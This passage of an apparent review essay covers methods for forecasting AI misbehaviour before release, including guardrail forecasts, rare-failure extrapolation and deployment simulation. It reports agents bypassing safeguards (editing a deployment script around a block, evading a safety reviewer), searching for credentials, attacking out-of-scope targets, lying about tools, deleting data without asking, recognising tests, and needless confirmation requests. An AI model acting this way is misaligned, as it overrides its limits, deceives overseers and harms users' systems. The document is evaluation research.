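| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
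| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

Compulsory forecasts made all four models safer on the office tasks, although GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of the work. On the household tasks, Gemini did much better with compulsory forecasts and GLM did worse. Optional forecasts made little difference to office safety and lowered it for two models. Compulsory forecasts also used 6.3 times as many tokens on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

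The smaller differences on household tasks may not be due to the forecasts. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested an optional forecast on these tasks, yet it completed 22.0% of them safely when forecasts were available and 27.5% when they weren't. Chance, or the mere presence of the forecasting tool, can apparently shift the result by more than five percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues found the forecasts unreliable when they had seven models predict risks in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead on office tasks. Several models missed many more risky actions when predicting beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because it mostly reflects the harmless actions.

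The agents also used the forecasts poorly, which Zhao and colleagues call the "prediction-to-action gap". On office tasks, agents changed their proposed action after about nine in ten optional forecasts, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%. In one run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published without checking further.

To test whether the content of the forecasts mattered, the researchers altered the compulsory forecasts given to Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and the completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the forecasts, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe actions appeared risky, the safety score was 90.1 and the completion score was 13.7.

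Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't require valid forecasts. The test with irrelevant text is weak evidence for this, because only the explanation was missing. The guardrail still had the original verdict on whether each action was risky and could still block it. The results with reversed forecasts probably have more to do with the safety score, since an agent breaks few rules when a guardrail blocks its harmless actions and it can do very little.

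Another test replaced the forecast with the real result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and the agent still broke rules later in its runs. More accurate forecasts of single actions would probably not have helped much, because an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a violation several steps later.

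### From a thousand tests to a million uses

A language model can pass every test before release and still misbehave once millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred. They use the fact that a query the model usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries. For each test query, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

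Very small probabilities add up over many queries, just as a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run. A larger set of queries is also likely to include some that are riskier than any in the test. To predict how risky, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

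log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then use it to calculate the score that only one query in n should exceed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 0.03% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 1.8%. Then −log p has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a p of 14%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a p of 37%. A developer could forecast that some user will find a query that works more than a third of the time, without having seen one that works even 2% of the time.

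Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which let ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail. Those forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

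In another test, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Real agents may also behave differently from a model that answers multiple-choice questions.

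The forecast will be wrong if the line bends beyond the ten fitted points, and ten points from one small test can easily give the wrong slope. The forecast also depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, although they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Even if its queries come from the right distribution, a small test can miss a separate cause of failure. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including the phrase. In that case, its ten highest scores will come from unrelated queries, and the test will contain no evidence about what the phrase does.

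The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests. Deployed language models answer billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would depend on the line staying straight over a range at least 1,000 times wider than the one in the study.

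## Can records of past deployments predict how a new AI model will behave?

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues need test queries that resemble the ones real users will send. A company that already runs a chatbot has plenty of these in its records. The recorded replies come from an older model and may poorly predict how its successor will behave, but the situations leading up to them are still useful. Williams and colleagues therefore keep the situations, discard the old replies and have the new model answer instead, a method they call deployment simulation.

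These methods simulate the deployment rather than the agent, because the new model itself supplies the behaviour. This avoids the problem of the blue sign, as long as an earlier user has shown the chatbot one.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
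2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for a grader (another language model), and count how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

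If the grader flags K of N replies, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1). If it flags none of 100,000 replies, the forecast is about 0.5 per 100,000 instead of zero.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

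### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's existing tests use "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on disallowed content, in cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

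Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time. Without those cases, the simulation would be right on 9 of 10 changes and the challenging prompts on 7. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right on 20 and the prompts on 16. The simulation still does better in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin than in the headline results.

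Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and behaviour. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

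The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Simulation | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

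The simulation caught the tripling of lies about tools, which a forecast of no change could never do. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly vanish, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. (In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.)

The simulation scored better than the forecast of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only behaviours for which the forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows beforehand which behaviours those will be.

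Before release, a developer can see where the simulated rate of a behaviour differs from the last real rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. Each was closer to the model's actual rate for four of the eight.

Some of the error comes from biases in the simulation that persist from model to model. The simulation estimated harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing one simulated rate with another removes much of this bias, which helps explain why the method predicts the direction of a change better than the rate itself.

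Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the results. The original forecasts of disallowed content did not significantly outperform rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts did (p = 0.006), but correcting a mistake in those estimated rates weakened the result to p = 0.047. Because they made that correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final figure as confirmation.

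The audit in step 3 has a good but very short record. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, run in hindsight, would have found it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, and it was fairly common, so we can't tell how well the audit would detect rarer kinds.

### Wrong situations or wrong environment

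A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers messages from its own users in the simulation, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

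r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations, so it measures the error from mismatched situations. The second compares a simulation with reality on the same population of conversations, so it measures the error from the environment. If one bracket is 2 and the other is ½, the errors cancel and the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

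The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves users, a problem they have since fixed.

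This is encouraging, because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will type. But the situations matter too, since misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the model's instructions during the deployment. Still, the variation suggests using the most recent conversations available. The GPT-5.4 forecasts drew on a longer period.

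OpenAI has continued to use the method, but changes to it have made its accuracy harder to judge. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model answer messages from GPT-5.4's users to forecast its behaviour. By the time GPT-5.6 was ready, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to check those forecasts fairly against GPT-5.5's real behaviour. It instead compared that behaviour with a new simulation based on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and some errors were too large to be explained by chance.

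### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact servers, and a new model will make calls that aren't in the old record. Reconstructing every system as it was when the record was made is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict.

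Williams and colleagues have another language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could draw on four sources:

- The original session. If the new agent repeats a call from the record, it can get the same result, including any failure of the tool. This helps less when the new agent takes a different route.
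- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulating model can run commands and return the real output.
- A database of calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a language model judge the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with none of these sources and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

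A judge that can't tell two endings apart may still miss a difference in how often a rare failure occurs. Running GPT-5.4 on its own old sessions gives better evidence, because the simulation produced roughly the same rates of misbehaviour as the real agent. Later simulations were somewhat easier to spot. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was the judge, simulated sessions by the same model passed for real 42% of the time.

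The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the model would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring found an increase of similar size. However, some of the sessions in the simulation came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on an older model's records.

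OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a more recent simulation. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 coding tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's runs for severe misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one of the severe cases, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use inside the company and warns that outside users may bring different tasks.

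### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Real conversations should give fewer clues than invented ones. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2, in a separate session, classify complete records of its own runs as tests or real use.

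It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. The figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

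A search of the model's written reasoning also found remarks about how someone might grade or monitor the model in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

The simulated rate of 5.1% is slightly below the real one, which seems odd. In an online discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one participant suggested that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, which also happens in real use.

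The advantage looks smaller for newer agents. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning suggested it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Because the original sessions came from a mixture of models, OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's comparison of real and simulated runs, in which the judge took Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, though the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down.

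Invented scenarios worked less well. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had the opposite problem, because Astra misbehaved in its tests. The institute gave Astra difficult security challenges with simulated tools, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet that were not part of the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in it. The tests overstate the danger if Astra attacks only when it thinks the environment is fake, but the institute could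 not yet tell whether that was so.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside evaluators can't see private conversations with ChatGPT, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

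Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonest behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the analysis with five models. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original conversations never did it. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little of that kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

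Because anyone can use WildChat, it can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models by four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to classify which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test scenarios. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

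This agreement may mean that ordinary chats and high-stakes scenarios reveal the same underlying tendencies, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failings such as poor instruction-following. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. There were no real rates to compare with for the other companies' models. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run such checks on their own data, but the checks described here are all OpenAI's.

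### What old conversations leave out

Severe failures may be too rare to appear in a simulation. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion messages a day could misbehave 5,000 times a day. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, or extrapolating from the riskiest queries as Jones and colleagues do, might help predict some of these failures.

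Neither would help with failures that depend on something the new model can do and the old one couldn't. People don't ask a chatbot to manage a project for a week if they know it will fail within an hour, so the old records contain no such requests. A new tool or a change in who uses the product creates the same gap. The forecasts worked across several versions of GPT-5, which people used in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the forecasts would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Bellot and colleagues make the same point more generally in their theory of environment shifts.

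OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of such a jump. When staff began using a model designed to work unattended for very long periods, it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also replayed some sessions with new safeguards, but notes that a replay won't always repeat the original behaviour, because of chance and because the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

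Long runs are a particular problem for deployment simulation because it generates only the next reply or, for a coding agent, the final turn. Everything before that comes from the older model's recorded run. If the new model had a 90% chance at each turn of keeping the conversation on its recorded course, it would have only a 12% chance of still being on that course after 20 turns. The simulation never shows the situations that the new model would have reached instead. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a chat, but the experiments were preliminary, and small differences have far more time to grow in an agent's run of several hundred steps.

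The forecasts also depend on the grader, and step 5 can't reveal the grader's mistakes. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags another 10. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 15, so the forecast will look perfect even though two thirds of the flagged cases are false. The two rates will also match if the grader misses the same kinds of cases before and after release.

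Graders may miss more cases, because they often rely on a model's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Since the company identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by judging that reasoning, part of the fall from 73 severe flags to 34 could come from poorer detection. Poorer detection probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better on tests scored on the model's actions. In one of these tests, a safety reviewer blocked a command, and Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs while Astra never did.
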